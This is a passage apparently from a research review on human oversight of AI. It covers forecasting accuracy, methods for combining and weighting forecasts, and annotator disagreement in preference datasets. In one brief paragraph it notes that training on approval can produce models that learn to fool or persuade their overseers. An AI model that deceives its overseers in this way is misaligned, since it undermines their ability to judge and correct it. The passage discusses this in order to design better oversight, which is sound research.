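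*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) repeats a well-known claim that the project was more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Some forecasters dispute this claim. Even if it is true, it applies to the project's combined forecasts, after training, teamwork and statistical adjustment, so it doesn't show that an individual amateur is more accurate than an individual specialist.

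### The dispute over training and teams

The later paper *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

However, volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so someone could look skilled by picking easy questions or waiting until the outcome was nearly certain. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model that separated these choices from underlying ability. It reports that the effects of teamwork and training on ability shrank, largely disappeared or in some cases reversed. Superforecasters also differed from other people in their strategic choices, which makes it harder to say what their advantage consisted of.

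In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are part of forecasting skill. The original analysis had also compared people's scores within each question, and the effects remained after allowing for the date of the first forecast and the number of updates. Mellers proposes a joint experiment with the critics in which everyone forecasts the same events over the same period.

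The critics' definition of ability is more relevant to oversight, because an overseer usually has to judge whatever answer comes next. Knowing which questions to skip would still help an overseer who can pass difficult cases to someone else.

The tournament's scoring rule may also have had a flaw that teams could exploit. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) estimates that the flaw might have given the project an unfair advantage of 10% to 20%. But the company that grew out of the project reports that the superforecasters beat the other research teams by 35% to 72%, so they would have won even without that advantage.

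### Combining forecasts

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them. The Good Judgment Project's best method also gave more weight to people with better records and to recent forecasts, then moved the result away from 50%, a step statisticians call extremizing. According to *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018), such adjustments allowed team forecasts to beat prediction markets, where traders' bets set the probability.

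Extremizing makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two doctors each put the chance of kidney damage at 50%, then each see a different, independent test that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%. A doctor who saw both tests would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and conclude the chance was 84%. Each doctor's estimate stays closer to 50% because they haven't seen the other test, and averaging doesn't correct for this. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts never makes the best use of what the forecasters know.

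A common formula raises the odds to a power *a*:

adjusted probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Suppose three overseers put the chance that a dose is harmful at 80%, 70% and 60%, and their past Brier scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. One simple rule makes each overseer's weight inversely proportional to their past score, which gives weights of 50%, 33% and 17%. The weighted average is 73%, compared with 70% if everyone counts equally. With *a* = 2, the formula raises the weighted average to 88%.

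Whether 88% is a better forecast than 73% depends on the group's track record. The adjustment improves the Brier score if doses given a weighted average of 73% turn out to be harmful more than about 81% of the time, the midpoint between the two figures. The organisers therefore need past questions with known answers to set *a*. Tetlock's tournament data supported large adjustments. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives the example of a diverse group's 30% becoming 15% or 10%, which corresponds to an *a* of about 2 or 2.6.

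If the two doctors both saw the same test, they should stay at 70%. Most overseer panels are closer to this case because their members read the same AI answer or the same debate. Extremizing would make such a panel more confident in any mistake its members share.

### Cooke's method for weighting experts

Specialists often have no forecasting record. The mathematician Roger Cooke's solution, set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, is to test them first. The experts estimate quantities in their field whose true values the organisers know but the experts don't. For each quantity, they give three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

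If an expert's ranges are accurate, 5% of the true values should fall below the low figure, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above the high figure. With 20 questions that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. Cooke measures the mismatch between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares *q*:

mismatch = 2N Σ s ln(s / q), summed over the four bands, where N is the number of questions

An expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone with perfectly accurate ranges would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert did. The organisers calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

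Suppose the counts of true values in one cardiologist's four bands are 2, 8, 8 and 2, which gives a mismatch of about 1.8 and an accuracy score of 0.62. A second cardiologist's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of the true values lie outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The mismatch is about 20 and the accuracy score is roughly 0.0001. The first cardiologist will have nearly all the influence on the combined estimate, even if the second gives much narrower ranges.

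This method gives weight to an expert's knowledge of the subject only when the expert also knows the limits of that knowledge. It works better for estimates, such as how far a patient's kidney function will fall, than for choosing between two long answers. The test quantities also have to resemble the real ones, because an expert who knows typical patients well may be overconfident about unusual ones.

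### Subjects on which specialists did better

Tetlock later found a clear case in which expertise helped. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would have border changes or secessions over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, report that the specialists were more accurate than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

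*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a commentary by the same team, scores each group on how reliably it gave higher probabilities to cases that happened than to cases that didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to 0.75. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, which did acquire nuclear weapons, an average chance of 71% to 75%, compared with 51% to 54% from generalists.

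The commentary adopts the political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise should help most when a subject has regular causes that are not obvious to outsiders. Experts should have little advantage when the causes are so obvious that everyone gets the answer right, or when events are so irregular that nobody does. For example, a country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, but borders change for many local reasons. By this reasoning, a cardiologist's expertise should help more with a question about a drug dose than with one about how patients will react to a new hospital policy.

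The nuclear result rests on only three countries that acquired weapons. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring them within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues say that if Iran had built a bomb and led other countries to do the same, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared quickly.

Accurate forecasting can depend on practice at forecasting as well as subject knowledge. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* warns against assuming that specialists with no forecasting training would beat a large group of practised non-specialists. It notes that one such group, on the forecasting site Metaculus, appears to have beaten experts in infectious disease modelling on several questions.

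### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, presents the experts' subject knowledge and the superforecasters' record of short-term accuracy as different grounds for trusting their forecasts. Participants exchanged arguments and tried to persuade one another.

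Months of discussion changed little, and the groups remained far apart. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says that experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%.

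Critics suggested that participants hadn't engaged seriously with each other's arguments. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI with 22 people in two groups, one that began at about a 25% risk of catastrophe and another that began at about 0.1%. Karger says that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each, came to understand each other's arguments, and still converged very little. They also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the dispute, but the best one they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so much of the disagreement was about what would happen after that and how soon.

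This is discouraging for panels that hope to settle hard questions by discussion. If an expert and a trained adjudicator disagree about whether an AI research plan is dangerous, more time may help them understand their disagreement better without bringing them to a verdict.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scores 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

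| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam questions | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, the reading questions | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but were less accurate there. Superforecasters had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts had predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in their own fields, and in AI that expectation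 was right. The four AI results also reflect one general trend, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated successes would be.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

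People's short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. A developer who chose judges by their forecasting records would therefore not necessarily get people who worry more, or less, about dangerous AI.

### Does a good record carry over?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that a forecaster's record deserves trust only in the domain where they earned it, because people often have good judgement in their own field and poor judgement elsewhere. On this view, superforecasters proved themselves on short-term geopolitics, but their predictions about AI benchmarks show that the skill didn't carry over. It would be better to defer to people who have been right about the same kind of question, or who make arguments about it that others can check.

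The main reply is that many important questions span several domains. Predicting the effects of a new AI system may require knowledge of computing, regulation and how businesses adopt technology, and no one has a proven record in all three. A "domain expert" can then be just someone with strong opinions about part of the problem. On the resolved tournament questions, superforecasters' general skill let them match specialists overall, but they did worse in a field that was changing unusually fast, which supports a moderate position. In the heart patient's case, a good record of forecasting elections would be a reason to test someone on medical trials, but a poor reason to skip the test.

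### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as selected professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935).

For yes-or-no questions, *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers the previous contest, explains the points as

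100 × ln(bot team's probability for the outcome / professional team's probability for the outcome)

The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. A score of −20 means that if the professionals typically gave the right outcome a 50% chance, the bots gave it about 41%. In the spring contest, Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on separate questions, much as the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters. It combined most forecasts by taking the median.

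Selecting the best bots made a large difference. The ten best did as well as the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, but their number in the top ten fell from nine in the spring to six.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion, but less securely. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. It had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistics to compare them with later AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using the 2024 predictions as a baseline, although the company sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer. Some of the questions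 also show a current market price, which a bot can copy. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the displayed price, and that none demonstrably beat it.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

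These results weaken one argument for the trained adjudicator. In 2019, a person unusually skilled at weighing evidence could do something no machine could. If an AI judge can now weigh public evidence equally well, a human adjudicator has to contribute something else, such as judgments whose errors differ from the AI's or authority over questions of value. Combining the ten professionals' forecasts with the ten bots' would show whether their errors differ enough to improve accuracy.

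### From forecasting events to judging AI

Selecting people by their track record is the easiest part to copy. A developer could ask several hundred experts and lay people to estimate the probability that each of 50 AI answers is correct, keep the best few, and test them again on new answers before trusting them. The second test is essential because some candidates may do well on the first by luck. Brief training takes little enough time to be worth including, even though researchers dispute its effect. The most relevant lesson from the Good Judgment Project would be to start with how often the AI is right on similar questions, then adjust for the answer at hand.

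The Brier score can be misleading for people who approve an AI agent's actions. If 1% of those actions are harmful, an approver who gives every action a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.02, which looks excellent, but would never pick out a harmful action. The developer should therefore measure resolution separately or plant known harmful actions in the test.

Forecasters also learn from feedback that most overseers lack. Questions in the project's first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and participants then saw their scores. Mellers and colleagues point out that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who are all well calibrated, also get clear and repeated feedback. Someone who approves a safety argument for a superhuman AI might learn of a mistake years later or never.

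Training a model on approval favours answers that fool the overseer. Forecasting tournaments do not test for this, because no one chooses the world's events to fool forecasters. Researchers would therefore still need to test proven forecasters, alongside specialists, on answers from a model that has already learned to persuade.

Explanations also matter more in oversight than in forecasting tournaments. Karger notes that the Good Judgment Project did not measure the quality of forecasters' explanations, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number without reasons. A developer who is told that an AI's research plan has a 30% chance of being unsafe needs to know which part to fix.

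The developer could bring back some feedback by asking overseers to forecast the probability that a team of specialists, given a week, would find a serious error in an AI's answer. The specialists would review a random sample of answers, and the overseers would receive Brier scores within days. Crowdworkers, adjudicators and experts could all take part, and the developer could weight their forecasts by their scores. However, the scores would reward overseers for predicting the specialists' verdict, so an overseer who gave a high probability after noticing a real error would score worse if the specialists missed it.

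## Disagreement among annotators in preference datasets

Developers build preference datasets by collecting people's choices between AI answers. No later event shows which answer was better, as one would for a forecast, so developers often judge a dataset's quality by how well its annotators agree. Agreement can hide shared mistakes, but disagreement is harder to interpret, because annotators may have been careless, understood the question differently, wanted different things or had no real opinion. Hiring more accurate annotators helps with only some of these problems.

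### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can look high just because most items deserve the same label. Suppose two annotators check 100 answers and each calls ten of them harmful. Both call the same 82 answers safe and the same two harmful, so they agree on 84. If each had picked ten answers at random, we would still expect them to agree on 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

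Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, observed agreement is 84% and chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. If each annotator had called half of the answers harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68. A weighted version counts ratings that are close on a scale as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, works with any number of annotators and with missing labels.

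The correction changes how the early figures from AI developers look. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019), people chose the best of four texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reported agreement on pairs of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) covered general chatbot answers. The last column of the table applies the formula above, with chance agreement set at 25% for four options and 50% for two.

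| Developer and year | People compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Researchers with one another, four options | 60% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Researchers with hired labellers, four options, summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Researchers with hired labellers | 77% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Screened labellers with one another | 72.6% | 0.45 |
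| OpenAI, 2022 | Unscreened labellers with one another | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |

The corrected figures for agreement among OpenAI's researchers are almost the same for 2019 and 2020, although the uncorrected figure is much higher for 2020. In 2022, labellers who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with one another less than those who had not taken it. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the AI and did not filter them by agreement. In OpenAI's 2020 project, using the most common label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as we would expect if some of the disagreement was random error.

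### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref, a public preference dataset, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts labelled each comparison on a five-point scale. The dataset's creators assumed that annotators within a group do not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this assumption and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons.

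When a group has only two members, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the group's label depends on the analyst's rule for resolving it. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on that rule. Jha avoided the problem by concentrating on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting "tie" as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, Jha compared recruited experts with the benchmark's creators. These two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 similarly clear items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

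These differences don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose all four annotators come from the same population, and each independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. The two experts will agree with each other, and so will the two crowdworkers, on about 46% of comparisons. On about 11% of those, the two pairs will pick opposite answers by chance. Comparing two pairs of experts would show how often pairs from the same group disagree, but MultiPref has only two experts per comparison. It also has no reference answers, so we can't tell which group was right when they differed.

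Jha then ranked the six models by how often each won. The experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels produced the same order, and this also happened with the six models in MT-Bench.

Crowdworkers and experts can disagree on many individual comparisons and still produce similar average win rates, because their disagreements partly cancel. Suppose the two groups name opposite winners on 92 of 1,000 comparisons between models A and B. If the crowdworkers favour A on 50 of these and B on 42, using their labels instead of the experts' gives A only eight more wins, which raises its win rate by 0.8 percentage points.

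In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so most were large enough for the models to keep their order. Jha estimates that the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping places, and that at least one model would have moved in 28% of repeated samples. A longer ranking fits more models into the same range, which narrows the gaps. With evenly spaced models, the chance that at least one moves rises to 86% for ten models and 99.97% for twenty. Jha assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, but could check this on only six models.

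Disagreements that cancel out in win rates can still affect a reward model trained on the labels, because it matters which comparisons the groups label differently. For example, crowdworkers might prefer model A's fluent but wrong answers on 46 medical questions where experts prefer model B, and prefer B on 46 requests for poems where experts prefer A. The two models' win rates would be the same with either group's labels, but a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to favour fluent medical errors. Purely random differences would still mostly average out. Jha did not train reward models, and presents the risk to them as a conjecture.

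Jha tested AI judges, which developers often validate by measuring how well they agree with people. Three openly available models each judged a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons twice, with the answers in both orders. When only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were counted, all three models agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Over all comparisons, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them could be due to chance. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but could not check this. Developers who report how often an AI judge agrees with "humans" should therefore specify which humans. Answer order was a bigger problem than the choice of annotators, since swapping the answers reversed between 24% and 45% of the judges' verdicts.

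### Mistakes, unclear instructions and matters of taste

The traditional explanation for disagreement is that somebody made a mistake. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own choices, provides some evidence for this. To check the test's AI judges, the researchers had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 answers, with about five workers per answer. Agreement between an individual worker and the average of the other workers had an alpha of only 0.32, while agreement between the AI model o3 and the workers' average reached 0.58. When the researchers inspected cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they usually sided with o3, and thought the workers might have lacked time or subject knowledge. But the researchers had written the standard that o3 was applying, so they were not neutral.

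Disagreement can also come from a question that combines several others. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers asked which answer was better overall agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Presumably some of them had given safety more weight than others did in the overall judgment. Splitting the question takes little extra effort and doesn't require better annotators, though in this case it removed only a small part of the disagreement.

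In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA. After setting aside cases where everyone was nearly indifferent, they found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They developed a list of causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset, then classified another 50 from each, allowing several causes per disagreement.

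| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Headings, lists and other formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Factual errors or other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences rather than annotator mistakes. Classifying the causes takes judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. The table also can't include errors that every annotator missed.

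Many developers keep only the majority's choice when they train a reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had been divided as when they had agreed. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at recognising divisive comparisons, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

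### When groups of people differ

If disagreement reflects different values, the outcome depends on who takes part. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to include some that were controversial or important to them. At the start of each conversation, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply.

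The models' rankings changed with the participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among people in the United States, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, since even random samples of 100 people ranked the top ten models quite differently.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the representative US and British samples, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how highly the rest of the population had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that other people liked less. In the US sample, all-male groups tended to choose worse models for everyone else. On average, the population liked the choices of all-white groups of 100 at least as much as those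 of representative groups of 100, but people who weren't white liked them less.

No model suited everyone. In the United States, even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if people chose at random. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the real range of preferences is probably wider.

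PRISM's participants mostly rated different conversations, which makes it hard to separate differences between people from differences between topics. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited similar numbers from different age and ethnic groups, and removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These checks detect low effort, so they are less likely than a filter based on agreement with the majority to remove people for unusual opinions.

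Most projects use three to five raters per item, so the result depends heavily on who happens to be available. If 40% of the population considers a conversation unsafe, a majority of three random raters will call it unsafe 35% of the time. With the 104 raters who remained in DICES, a majority would call it unsafe less than 2% of the time.

Which group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest chance-corrected agreement. White raters had the highest share of people choosing the most popular answer, and multiracial raters had the lowest. Each group had between 13 and 25 members, so these patterns may not hold for the wider population.

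Demographic categories may miss most of the variation between people. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Prolific workers to rate the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). The workers' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. The researchers had deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to dangerous, which reduces the share of variation that personal traits can explain. Still, a panel with the right mix of ages, incomes and ethnic groups could easily miss important differences of opinion.

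### Ratings without a settled preference behind them

Methods for representing different values assume that people have stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

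Some PRISM participants rated nearly identical material more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the request and reply were identical. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These labels are the researchers' interpretations. PRISM participants rated up to four replies side by side, so a plain greeting might have scored lower next to a livelier one. Such a rating would still be meaningful, but only relative to the other replies.

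The paper's most striking result concerns the harm ratings in *PluriHarms*. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random selection of their ratings

An inconsistency score near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. In simulations with five raters per request, removing the inconsistent raters reportedly changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

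The true effect of removing the less consistent raters may be smaller. The paper's appendix reports that verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%) when only the more consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did. Adding the two counts gives about 18.7%.

A rater with a high inconsistency score may still have reliable judgement. *PluriHarms* contains milder and more dangerous requests on the same themes. A careful rater might give 10 to a question about recognising the signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods, while someone who gives 80 to both would look more consistent. Removing "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove people who pay attention to the details and keep those who react to the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

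Scores for pairs of requests that were considered equivalent are better evidence of unstable judgement. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. But there were only three pairs in total, and a single researcher decided that they were equivalent.

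Demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted which annotators would be inconsistent, so a developer can't screen them out with a background questionnaire. Ghafouri and colleagues instead recommend showing annotators some items they have already rated. Repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, would identify people whose ratings are close to random. This check needs no reference answers, so it is useful for superhuman oversight, but it would miss someone who confidently makes the same mistake every time.

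### Several acceptable answers

Asking annotators to pick a single best answer can create disagreement where they would have been happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI answers as acceptable or unacceptable, with no limit on how many they could accept. For each of 107 requests, many on culturally or politically sensitive topics, three people judged three answers. The paper's example of such a disagreement is the date of Malaysia's independence. One person may answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, while another may prefer 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

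On 79% of the requests, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A developer who kept only the most popular answer would discard the others, which Chua and colleagues call hidden consensus. In one case, all three participants accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted an answer that balanced moral principles against career obligations.

The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each decision had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, two or more answers would still have won a majority on about 80% of requests. The figure is therefore weak evidence that particular groups of people shared particular views. However, participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements, and a forced choice would have hidden this.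 If two answers are both acceptable, it matters much less which annotator chose between them.

### Choosing whose labels count

When annotators' values conflict, a majority vote gives the decision to whichever group supplies the most annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) describes a system in which the developer instead chooses explicitly how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. A model trained on each annotator's past labels then predicts how that person would judge a new item. The system draws many juries with the chosen composition and combines their predicted verdicts.

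Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a group that an online comment mocks. If 70% of them consider the comment toxic and 30% of other annotators agree, only 34% of the whole pool will call it toxic. On a twelve-person jury with eight seats for the targeted group, the average rises to 57%, and the comment will usually count as toxic. The allocation of seats changes the verdict even though nobody's opinion has changed. The jurors never see the new comment, so a model predicts their votes, and it may predict badly for people who left few labels or whose views have changed. The developer also still has to decide how many seats each group deserves.

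Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, which helps with that decision. Annotators can extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning the developer should follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if it disagrees. OpenAI's 2022 project mostly used the first role, since its researchers wrote that they were training the model on their own preferences and screened labellers partly by whether they agreed with the researchers. Coyne classifies *Jury Learning* under authority.

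The table adapts Coyne's recommendations.

| Question | Suitable judges | What to do when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Is this drug dose correct? | People who judge such questions accurately | Look for the mistake |
| Would this community find the joke offensive? | A representative sample of the community | Record how many people object |
| Should a chatbot take sides in a political controversy? | A representative group whose decision binds the developer | Use a fair decision procedure, such as a vote |
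| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | People who understand the developer's wishes | Clarify the instructions |

Agreement among annotators is a useful check when they are trying to find the same correct answer or apply the developer's standard, but it is the wrong target when they are supposed to represent a divided population. If 40% of a community finds a joke offensive, annotators who represent that community well should disagree about it, and dropping the minority as "unreliable" would make the sample less representative. Coyne adds that developers shouldn't claim public authority for their system if they overrule annotators whenever they dislike the result.

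Questions of fact can also need people from different backgrounds. Someone who has been the target of a coded insult may recognise harm that others overlook. The purpose of diversity here is to find more harms, so a developer might include members of a small minority at well above their share of the population.

For most outputs that an overseer sees, no single group is suited to make the whole judgement. In the heart patient's case, people who have proved accurate on such questions should judge the likely effects of the lower dose, although Jha's results suggest that two experts may disagree. Patients should then judge whether those effects are worth accepting. Coyne recommends collecting such judgements separately, with different annotators and instructions for each. The developer still has to decide how much each judgement should count in the final score, which again raises the question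 of whose judgement should settle it.

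## How far experts agree when they grade AI work in their own field

Most experiments that compare overseers use experts' verdicts as the reference answers. If the experts disagree, these experiments can only roughly measure other people's accuracy.

Suppose two cardiologists mark AI answers as acceptable or unacceptable and agree 77% of the time. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. An experimenter who takes one cardiologist's verdicts as the truth will then score an overseer with true accuracy *p* as

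measured accuracy = 0.87p + 0.13(1 − p)

When the cardiologist's grades are the answer key, a perfect overseer scores 87% and a crowdworker who is right 70% of the time scores 65%, so a true gap of 30 points looks like 22. Someone who gave the same grades as the cardiologist, mistakes included, would score 100%. The calculation assumes that every answer really is either acceptable or unacceptable, which some experts would dispute.

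### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. Four AI models had each answered 90 messages, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each response. They scored eight qualities from 1 to 5, including correctness, empathy and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response explained the AI's limits. Before rating the responses, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples.

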